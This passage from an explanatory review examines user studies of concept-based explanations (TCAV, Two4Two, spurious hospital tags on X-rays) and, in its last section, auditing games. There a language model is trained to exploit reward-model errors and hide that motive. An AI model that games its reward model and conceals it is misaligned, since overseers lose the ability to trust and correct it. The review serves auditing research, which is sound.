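| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The group with 32 concepts was larger because each of its members judged only five photographs, while everyone else judged ten.

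For the concept groups, the prediction column gives the accuracy of the scene that scored highest after the workers ticked the concepts, not the accuracy of the scene they chose themselves. It therefore measures how well the formula works when people supply its inputs, and a worker who ticked accurately but understood nothing about the network would do well. The comparison group's figure has a different weakness, because its members could work out from the examples that scene A was, say, a bedroom and then classify the new photograph themselves, much as the language models did once they knew what Class_0 meant.

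Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage over example photographs, but their study was too small to settle this. The best concept group was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the comparison group, but accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points in the concept group and 30 in the comparison group. If those standard deviations describe differences between workers, the result is compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 20-point advantage for concepts.

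People recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, and the share was 15 points lower with 32 concepts than with 8. They may have been overloaded, but longer lists also contained less obvious things, such as an ashcan or a pedestal, which are easy to miss even on a short list. Missing them had almost no effect on people's predictions, which were only about 1 point less accurate with 32 concepts than with 8.

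In the last part of the study, workers saw a chart showing that longer explanations matched the network more often, and chose the length they preferred. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, while 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16 and 21% chose 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. This limit rests on workers' preferences, their time and how many concepts they recognised, since their predictions were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16. The researchers also expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations than crowd workers would.

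The workers decided for themselves whether a photograph showed a chair. With TCAV, the meaning of "chair" depends on the example pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one on each of two collections of photographs. The classifiers mostly separated the concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1, and for "chair" it was 0.03. Two analysts could therefore both report a score for "chair" while measuring almost unrelated directions, and a reader who knew only the word could not tell.

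### Recognising concepts in recent user tests

Several user tests from 2025 and 2026 measure whether people understand the concepts, not whether they can predict the model's answer. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people photographs with one region highlighted. Each photograph came with five groups of picture segments, each illustrating a concept that a method had found for the same class. People chose the group the region belonged to. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) gave 58 people the same task. Their method builds a CAV for each concept from segments of photographs.

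Both teams compared their own method with ACE and MCD, two older methods that also find concepts automatically. They also asked which concepts people could recognise.

| Concepts found by | Matched (Grobrügge and colleagues) | Recognisable (Grobrügge and colleagues) | Matched (Elisha and colleagues) | Recognisable (Elisha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own method | 70% | 67% | 72% | 70% |
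| ACE | 43% | 46% | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 34% | 62% |

Grobrügge and colleagues call the share of correct matches "prediction accuracy", but it doesn't measure how well people predict the network's answer, because they can match a highlighted wheel to a group of wheels without knowing anything about the network. The task shows whether each concept is coherent and distinct from the others. MCD did badly because its concepts for a class looked alike, so people could often recognise one but not tell it from the rest. Scores are comparable only within a study, since ACE scored 15 points higher in the second study than in the first.

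In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. Some saw only the pictures that activated a concept most strongly, while others also saw which parts of those pictures were responsible. Marking the parts raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point. The paper's chart of this comparison covers only concepts that people who saw unmarked pictures rated 2.5 or lower on average. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher with a second group anyway, so some of the improvement in the chart could be due to chance.

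Ratings and matching tasks test whether people recognise a concept, which they must do before they can use it. But recognising concepts better doesn't necessarily help people predict the model's answers, as the crowd workers' results with 8 and 32 concepts suggest. These tests also can't show whether a concept matters to the model. A group of pictures that all show wheels would do well on both even if the network ignored wheels.

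*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does include a forward simulation test with people. Its text classifier finds its own concepts, measures how strongly each is present in a text, and calculates its answer as a weighted sum of those measurements. The explanation highlights the passages that activated each concept. If people see these highlights for the text they are judging, they face the same problem as the participants who were given local zebra scores. Highlighted praise in a film review suggests a positive answer, even to someone who has learned nothing about how the classifier would treat another review.

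## Abstract animals and the search for a model's biases

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people which attributes of an image a model relied on. They had planted two biases and measured the model's reliance on each, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. They decided against asking whether the model was fit for deployment, because in their pilot studies people approved models they knew were biased.

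### Peeky and Stretchy

The images come from Two4Two, a program that draws two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays in an extended position, while the other slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. The animal's colour can vary from blue to red and its blocks from cubes to spheres. Its posture and the background colour can also vary.

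*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) uses invented animals because people bring their own knowledge to natural photographs. In an earlier study with pictures of horses, some participants began reasoning about riding equipment. People have no prior beliefs about an invented animal such as a Stretchy, and they can learn to recognise one in minutes.

Leg position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between these values the legs don't show which animal it is, and a network can gain accuracy by using another clue. Sixt's team planted two biases:

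- **Colour** helps where the legs don't. In the overlap, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue, and this difference fades as the leg position becomes clearer.
- **Shape** adds nothing to what the legs show. Clear Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies rounder ones, but between 0.45 and 0.55 the shape is random.

Background and posture were unrelated to the class. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and compared the trained network's outputs to find out which attributes it used.

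| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median absolute change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. An R² near 0 means the same change in the attribute pushed some images towards Peeky and others towards Stretchy.

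The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. That division depends on measuring relevance by R². Rotating the animal changed the logit more than changing the shape of its blocks did, so a participant who called posture relevant had some justification, although the answer counted as wrong. TCAV scores use a similar idea of relevance, since an attribute that raises the logit on half of the images and lowers it on the other half should score about 0.5.

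### Three displays of one network

Every participant judged the same network, which classified 96.7% of test images correctly, but they saw one of three displays.

The baseline was a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output. Its five columns ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. The grid contained no explanation beyond the outputs, so participants had to work out what changed from column to column.

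The second display showed counterfactuals, which are altered images that receive a different output. The network was invertible, meaning that it could turn its internal features back into an image. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, the logit is $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$. Adding a multiple of the weights $w$ to the features and inverting the result gives

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big),$$

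which raises the logit by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot w$. Each row of the display showed one animal changing as α increased.

The third display showed automatically discovered concepts. Sixt and colleagues adapted a method from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020). It approximates the activations at each position in an image as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, and each direction serves as a concept. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, activations of (3, 1) are two times the first plus one times the second. The highlighted region for a concept consists of the positions where its direction has a large weight.

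The researchers took ten directions from a middle layer and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. Participants saw each concept as two rows of five images with highlighted regions, one row for positive values and one for negative. The concepts had no names, and participants saw no importance scores.

### Worse than guessing

Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. They predicted that, compared with the grid, people would do better with counterfactuals and worse with concepts. In a first study, 43 people had used only the grid, and only 49% of them judged colour correctly, so there was room for improvement.

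The main study had 240 participants with academic degrees, 80 per display. They watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Each person judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant and wrote a reason for every judgement. Two annotators read the reasons and removed 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or badly misunderstood the instructions, leaving 192.

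| Display | People kept | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of outputs | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives 31.7% for the concept group, but the five attributes average 32.2%. The difference between the concept and grid groups was highly significant. The exclusions probably didn't cause this difference. They removed 21 people from the concept group and only 9 from the grid group, and removing people who had misunderstood should have raised the concept group's accuracy.

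Guessing would score 50%, calling every attribute relevant would score 60%, and calling every attribute irrelevant would score 40%. The concept group scored lower than all three, so the display must have misled people. Most of the group rejected the three attributes that the network used and accepted the two that it didn't, including the background, which 81% judged relevant.

Participants did slightly better with counterfactuals than with the grid overall, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the leg and colour biases but made them worse at judging the background. These single-attribute comparisons were not in the registered plan, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result. The researchers trained a second network to measure what changed in the counterfactual images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position moved by 0.66 on average and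 background colour by 0.045. Twenty-one participants wrote that they had noticed the background changing, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant.

### What a highlighted region leaves out

Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One rejected leg position because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", not just the legs and the nearby spine. Another saw highlighted animals and wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

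The second participant had identified the central problem: a highlight shows where a concept is, but an animal's colour and shape are in the same place. Highlights for "blue" and "cubic" would both cover the blocks. Leg position is even harder to highlight because it is a relation between the legs and the spine, with no location of its own.

People could have looked for what the five images in a row had in common, but five images are too few to rule out coincidences. If an attribute had two equally common values, all five images would share the same value by chance in about one row in 16. With four such attributes besides the one that matters, nearly a quarter of the rows would contain at least one misleading coincidence.

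Overlap explains why people couldn't tell colour from shape, but not why so many accepted the background. The layer divided each image into a grid of only 8 by 8 cells, so highlights around an animal may have also covered some of its surroundings. The comments that Sixt and colleagues quote don't show whether this was the reason.

The concepts were also poor. Their correlations with the logit were between 0.21 and 0.34, so each accounted for only about 4% to 12% of the logit's variation. Leg position largely determined the network's answer, so a concept that measured it well should have had a much higher correlation. Probably none of the five concepts measured leg position well, in which case a better display could not have shown people one that did.

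One reason may be that Sixt and colleagues dropped a restriction from the method because the invertible network has negative activations. Zhang and colleagues had allowed only non-negative numbers, so that concepts could add to one another but never cancel out. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 157 people matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts. They were right 63% to 81% of the time with non-negative factorisation, but only 38% to 57% with principal component analysis, which has no such restriction. The concepts in the animal study may have been closer to those from principal component analysis.

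Highlighting can work well when a bias occupies its own part of the image. *CRAFT* (2022) tested discovered concepts on a classifier that separates huskies from wolves, a standard example in which the network relies on snow in the background. People studied images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new images. Averaged over three sessions, their accuracy was 62% without explanations and 82% with Grad-CAM's maps. The concepts from *CRAFT*, which keep the non-negative restriction, did better than Grad-CAM, and they also beat the other methods on a classifier of leaves. On a third classifier, which distinguished two species of fox, no method did better than giving no explanation. Discovered concepts can therefore help people, so the result with the abstract animals doesn't apply to all of them.

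### Whether a named concept would escape

With TCAV, an analyst could report separate scores for "blue" and "cubic". The reader would not have to infer either concept from a highlight, so it wouldn't matter that colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

The scores could still be wrong. In the training images, animals with cubic blocks usually have inward legs, so a CAV for "cubic" made from those images would partly represent leg position, just as the CAV for "red" partly represented triangles in Elements. Researchers can avoid this by using Two4Two to draw cubic and round animals with the same range of leg positions, but most real data sets don't allow such control.

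The choice of layer matters too. Sixt and colleagues measured the angle between the classifier's weights and the change in the network's final features when they altered one attribute. Suppose an analyst had CAVs with exactly these angles:

| Attribute | Angle to the weights | TCAV score | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 79.9° | 1 | 0.031 |
| Animal colour | 85.3° | 1 | 0.0067 |
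| Block shape | 88.5° | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Background colour | 89.7° | 1 | 0.00003 |

Only a linear step follows this layer, so TCAV would give the irrelevant background the same score as the legs. The squared cosine, which ICS uses, would separate them by a factor of about a thousand.

Named concepts would also have made the participants' task much easier. The questionnaire already listed the five attributes, so someone with a score for each could have copied the answers from the chart. A person looking for an unknown bias has no such list. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the main reason for discovering concepts automatically, since people may not think of the right ones to test. Its method, ACE, groups similar pieces of images and then ranks the groups by TCAV score. For basketball pictures, ACE ranked the players' jerseys above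 the ball, which an analyst who tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them.

User tests have mostly compared the two kinds of concept on how coherent they look. Ghorbani and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among six images. Participants succeeded 99% of the time with discovered concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. When people described a discovered concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 481 people, in which discovered directions were easier to recognise than single neurons. None of these researchers asked people what the model relied on.

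*User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, a dissertation by Schüßler, one of the animal study's two lead authors, concludes that hand-defined concepts are no alternative to discovered ones, because the model may not use the concepts people define. That is a fair objection to trusting a TCAV score, but it doesn't show that people would misread a correct one. Some evidence suggests that concept explanations can help people deal with a bias. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) describes earlier work in which people used them to decide what to prune from a biased model. Their choices worked better than random pruning and only slightly worse than fine-tuning.

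### Comparing with the plain outputs

In Sixt and colleagues' study, people with counterfactuals were right 84.5% of the time, but people with only a grid of sorted images did almost as well. Without the grid for comparison, 84.5% would have looked like strong support for counterfactuals, since guessing gives 50%. Anyone who can run a model can make such a grid, without access to its activations or gradients. People also find biases from results alone outside experiments, as Twitter users did when they discovered that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people.

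An explanation that beats another may still be no better than none, because the weaker one may do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with one group given no explanations and another given uninformative saliency maps, and concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results for the three classifiers in *CRAFT* are mixed. In relative terms, people given uninformative maps were 5% and 6% less accurate than people given no explanation on two of the classifiers, but 2% more accurate on the leaves.

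Schüßler argues that examples are more than a baseline and that practitioners should use them whenever possible. The animal study only partly supports this, because people using the grid judged colour correctly just 59% of the time in the main study. Some participants judged colour irrelevant because they saw blue animals of both kinds, as if a relevant attribute had to determine the kind of every animal.

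The grid also shows which attributes correlate with the output, whether or not the network uses them. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks, so the blocks would have become rounder across the grid even if the network had ignored shape. People would probably still have wrongly called shape relevant. In the study, 93% judged shape correctly and 59% judged colour correctly, although the network relied more on colour. This is consistent with people noticing the stronger pattern in the images.

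The study couldn't reveal this weakness, because both irrelevant attributes were independent of the class. A harder test would add an attribute correlated with the class but ignored by the network, like the colour of the bars in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. Both the grid and a carelessly made CAV could fail that test. Comparing the network's outputs for two images that differ only in that attribute would correctly show that the network ignores it.

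## Hospital tags on X-rays and the decision to deploy

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, showed people TCAV scores, which the study with the abstract animals had not done. They also checked TCAV scores on networks in which they had planted a fault. Been Kim was again a co-author.

They describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a tag that the hospital puts on its X-rays, but she doesn't know this. The tag is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Such faults also occur in practice. In 2019, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues showed that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. If the engineer already suspects the tag, she only needs a method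 that confirms her suspicion, but otherwise she needs one that alerts her to a fault she hasn't thought of.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals, each in a separate set of networks: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They call the tag and stripes visible signals and the blur a non-visible one.

They trained five networks on each of three sets of images, starting each network from a different random point. The first five learned from 12,282 X-rays of hands to sort them into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty. The second five learned from 5,778 X-rays of knees to grade arthritis from 0 to 4. The last five learned to recognise ten breeds of dog.

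Each signal appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag was on every image of a child before puberty and on no others. A network therefore still has to use the bones to tell the other four age groups apart.

### The spurious score

Adding a tag to the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's reliance on the signal. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the signal's class. They then added the signal and counted how often the network switched to that class. In symbols, let $\hat y(x)$ be the network's answer for image $x$, let $x_{+c}$ be the same image with signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that goes with the signal. The spurious score is

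$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x_{+c}) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a network classifies 40 of 200 untagged hand X-rays as "before puberty". We add the tag to the other 160. If the network now classifies 144 of those 160 as "before puberty", its score is 144/160, or 0.9. If it classifies only 8 of them that way, its score is 0.05.

A network that ignores the tag would still classify the 40 as "before puberty", so counting them would give it a score of 40/200, or 0.2, instead of 0.

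Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and all classes. They did not use networks with scores in between, so their experiments don't show whether TCAV can detect partial reliance on a signal.

The spurious score is a conflict test, like the one in which De Santis and colleagues put wrong tags on cucumbers. It can miss a weaker influence, because a tag that raises the logit without changing the answer doesn't affect the spurious score. TCAV could still give such a tag a score of 1, which would look like a false alarm if the network counts as normal.

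A normal network may also have other faults. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the score rules out reliance on their three signals but not reliance on anything else in the data.

### Three ways to compare explanations

The researchers then compared explanations of spurious and normal networks in three ways:

- To measure detection of a known signal, they took a spurious network's explanations for images with the signal and compared them with an ideal explanation, which gives all the credit to the signal.
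- To measure whether people would get a warning about an unknown signal, they compared spurious and normal networks on images without the signal. If the explanations are alike, someone who sees only such images has no reason to suspect a fault.
- To measure false alarms, they compared spurious and normal networks on images with the signal. If the explanations are alike, people may conclude that a normal network relies on the signal.

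For saliency maps, they used a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For TCAV, they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a significance threshold of 0.05. This test checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, and its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

The concepts for the hand X-rays were the planted signals and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge a child's age: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist marked these parts, and each concept had 325 images. The researchers computed CAVs at every hidden layer and repeated the training 100 times to test for significance.

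The concepts for the dogs included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. Crowd workers looked at one picture of each breed, and the researchers applied the workers' answers to the whole breed. A CAV for "floppy ears" therefore separates some breeds from others, and may partly represent anything else the floppy-eared breeds have in common.

### TCAV's results

| What the researchers checked | Tag | Stripes | Blur |
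|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV detects the signal when they test for it | yes | yes | no |
| The other concepts give a warning | no | no | no |
| TCAV raises a false alarm in normal networks | no | no | no |

The saliency maps also highlighted the tag. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. But they also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it, where their similarity to the ideal explanation for a network that did was 0.46 to 0.61. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms.

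This conclusion conflicts with other experiments, in which TCAV found significant effects for colour in a network that sorted bars by orientation and for texture in great white sharks. The X-rays may have been an easier test. The network that sorted the bars encoded colour perfectly, but if the normal networks never saw the tag in training, they may have encoded it less clearly. Adding the tag at random to X-rays of every age would make the test more like the one with the bars.

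The published result for false alarms is also hard to interpret. The researchers found no significant difference for TCAV using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Under their definition, this would mean that the normal network's explanation resembles the spurious network's, which is a bad result, but they count it as a good one. For known signals, a significant difference from the ideal explanation should be a failure, but they count it as detection. They probably made different comparisons for TCAV from the ones they define, and they also cite a test of the difference in means. Without knowing which scores they compared, we can't tell how strong the evidence against false alarms is.

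The result for unknown signals rests on not finding a difference, which is weak evidence if the test would often miss one. If each network contributed one score for each of the six parts of the hand, the largest gap between the distributions would have to be at least 5/6 to be significant. Nearly all of one network's scores would have to be higher than nearly all of the other's. The test would be much more sensitive with 100 scores per concept, but Adebayo and colleagues don't report how many they used.

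If they pooled the scores of all the concepts, the test would also not account for which score belongs to which concept. A network that scores 0.9 for the wrist and 0.2 for the fingertips would look the same as one with these scores reversed.

### Why the other concepts gave no warning

Even with a better test, the scores for the bones might not have shown that a network relied on the tag. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for finger joints that look typical of the age group and one for the tag. In a normal network, the gradient of the logit for "before puberty" is (1, 0), and in a spurious network it is (1, 6). The CAV for the joints is (1, 0), so the concept sensitivity and the TCAV score are 1 in both networks. The spurious network depends on the tag far more than on the joints, but only a CAV for the tag would show this.

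The score for the joints would change only if the network stopped using them for this class, or if they began to count against that class. Planting the signal in a single class makes a complete change less likely, because the network still has to use the bones for the other age groups.

The engineer would also have to notice the change. Adebayo and colleagues could compare each spurious network with a normal one trained for the same task, but she has only one network. If the wrist scored 0.6 instead of 0.9, she could not know that 0.9 was normal.

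TCAV's failure to detect the blur needs another explanation, because in that case the researchers did test for the right concept. The blur was hard to see, but that probably isn't the reason, because a CAV comes from the network's activations, and the network's spurious score showed that the blur strongly affected its answers. Pfau and colleagues' RCAV method also worked well on contrast changes that people could hardly see. Perhaps the blur moved different images' activations in different directions, so that no single direction represented it. The accuracy of the classifier used to make the blur CAV would help to test this idea, but Adebayo and colleagues don't report it.

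### A reply about the measures

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) objected that the three measures are hard to interpret and that their values can't be compared between different kinds of explanation. To show this, the paper replaced saliency maps with pure noise. The measure for known signals gave 0.965 for the noise and 1.000 for perfect maps, so someone who saw only the 0.965 would think the noise was an excellent explanation. For concepts, the paper used a distance instead of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, so this result does not directly undermine the TCAV findings.

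They proposed training a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. If its accuracy is 50%, the classifier has found nothing in the explanation that reveals the fault. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

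| Planted signal | Saliency maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% | 74% |

The second column is for explanations that list the training images that most influenced a prediction. The last column is for a method that extracts concept labels from the network, not for TCAV.

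For images without the planted signal, the classifier was still right 58% to 65% of the time with extracted concepts. This suggests that explanations of ordinary images can contain a trace of an unknown fault. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive this information and that researchers need new techniques to use it.

But the classifier had learned from the explanations of 70 networks with exactly the fault it had to detect, and the engineer has no such examples. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. To use the same approach, the engineer would have to plant the right signal in her own networks, and if she knew which signal to plant, she could test for it directly.

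### Two hundred people and a dog-breed classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and to give a reason for their rating. Participants judged normal and spurious networks using SmoothGrad saliency maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions.

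The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and told only one of them about possible spurious signals. They don't report the size of either group.

The paper describes the participants as practitioners, but according to the appendix, only 30 were machine-learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. Another 50 were very familiar with machine learning, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The main text refers readers to the appendix for details of recruitment and the statistical analysis, but the appendix gives only the participants' gender and experience and box plots of their ratings.

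These are the median ratings. An asterisk marks the results that the researchers report as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for informed participants who had no explanation. Uninformed participants did not reject it with any method. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only TCAV helped people, and only when the signal was visible and people already knew about it.

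The medians also allow a less favourable interpretation. With TCAV, uninformed participants rated the normal network 4 and the spurious one 3, while informed participants rated them 3 and 2. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which moved the spurious network below the middle of the scale. But the gap between the networks was one point in both groups, so the warning did not clearly make people better at telling them apart. The gap with SmoothGrad was also one point in both groups.

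TCAV looks better when compared with no explanation. Among informed participants, those with TCAV rated the spurious network two points lower than those without an explanation did, and both groups gave the normal network the same rating. But half of that difference arises because informed participants without an explanation preferred the spurious network, rating it 4 and the normal one 3. If they had rated both networks 3, TCAV's advantage would have been one point, as it was among uninformed participants.

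There may be a reason for their preference. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), the dissertation that followed, describes an earlier experiment with a dog-breed network that had learned to rely on the background. The network correctly classified 99.1% of test images with the same kind of background, while a normal network correctly classified 91.0% of ordinary images. People who see only predictions on images with the signal may therefore have good reason to prefer the spurious network.

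A one-point difference between medians may also depend on very few people. If the researchers had divided the 200 participants equally among the four explanations and two levels of information, each group would have had 25 members. The median of 25 ratings is the thirteenth lowest, so one person changing their rating can move it from 3 to 2.

The researchers compared the mean rating for each explanation with the mean rating without one. For each kind of network, they also ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the means of several groups differ by more than chance would explain, and a Tukey-Kramer test, which compares every pair of groups while adjusting for the number of comparisons. They report neither the means nor the p-values. Uninformed participants gave the normal network a median rating of 4 both with TCAV and with no explanation. The TCAV result has an asterisk, but without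 the means we can't tell which of the two was higher.

They also don't say whether the charts for uninformed participants included a score for the planted signal. If the charts did, these participants saw the evidence and either missed it or didn't think it mattered. Otherwise, the charts contained only concepts whose scores hadn't revealed the fault in the X-ray experiments, and nobody could have found it from them.

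### What a deployment rating measures

A low rating can mean that someone has found the fault, that the warning has made them suspicious of every network, or that they don't like the network's predictions. The warning lowered the normal network's median rating from 4 to 3, both among people with TCAV scores and among those with no explanation, which is some evidence of general suspicion. If a company tests its models this way, warning people may lead them to reject sound models.

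A high rating is ambiguous too, because people may approve a model they know is biased, as they did in the pilot studies of Sixt and colleagues. Informed participants with SmoothGrad maps may have noticed that the spurious network relied on the signal and still given it a 3, because it usually classified the breed correctly. SmoothGrad would then have helped more people than the ratings indicate. The same could be true of TCAV, so we can't tell from the ratings how many participants found the signal.

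Participants' written reasons could have distinguished these cases, but Adebayo and colleagues report only the ratings. Their design follows *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which 54 people saw saliency maps and rated dog-breed networks with several kinds of fault. Those participants also gave reasons, from which Adebayo concludes that they relied mostly on whether the network named the right breed, not on the maps. Judging by the predicted breed worked when a fault made the predictions obviously wrong, but ratings of the network that relied on the background varied widely.

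*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two older designs that measure detection more directly. In one, people say whether they would trust the model and identify its wrong reasons. In the other, they choose between two models that perform about equally well, only one of which has a fault. General suspicion affects both models equally, so it shouldn't change the choice. Tolerance of bias also matters less, because someone who would accept a biased model may still prefer an unbiased one.

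### Suspecting the right thing

TCAV tests only the concepts the analyst chooses, so the problem with unknown signals would remain even if this user study had no weaknesses. TCAV can confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag, but it gives an analyst who hasn't thought of tags no reason to look for them. Adebayo and colleagues advise analysts to choose the spurious concept beforehand and test it against the class it goes with.

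An analyst could instead test a long list of possible signals. With 20 signals and five classes, there would be 100 tests at each layer. Even if none of the signals mattered and the significance test worked perfectly, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about five false alarms. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0005, which would make real effects harder to find. As Adebayo points out, this approach works only if the real signal is on the list and the method rarely raises false alarms. The experiments with bars and sharks give reason to doubt that TCAV's false alarms are rare enough.

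Automatic discovery could add concepts that nobody thought of, but ACE begins by cutting images into pieces, so it can discover the tag only if the tag ends up in its own piece. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and did not work for the stripes or the blur. A quarter might be enough for the tag, because a dozen tags from 50 X-rays could form a recognisable group. The blur is a more basic problem because it changes the whole background instead of forming an object that ACE could cut out.

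## Language models with planted behaviours and the auditors who look for them

Researchers have turned the search for an unknown fault, like the engineer's hospital tag, into an experiment with language models. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden habit or aim, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

### A motive taken from an invented paper

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The planted motive was to give whatever answers a reward model would score highly, even where its scores are mistaken.

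Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later reused the game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and describe how the behaviours were planted. In the first stage, the model's training text included documents about an invented paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The other five can be used to check the planting, because a model that also acts on them probably learned them from the documents.

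*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can take part only once because they know the answer afterwards. Later studies therefore mostly used AI agents, which experimenters can restart as often as they like.

### Tools that use directions in activations

Auditors can chat with the model and sometimes search its training data. They may also have tools that, like TCAV, use directions in a layer's activations:

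- A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions so that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them, and people or another language model then name the directions. With TCAV the analyst chooses the concept beforehand. The autoencoder also shows only that a direction is active, while a TCAV score is meant to show whether the output responds to it.
- A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that reads from the activations whether a concept is present. It can be the same classifier that produces a CAV, but unlike a TCAV score it doesn't use the gradient.
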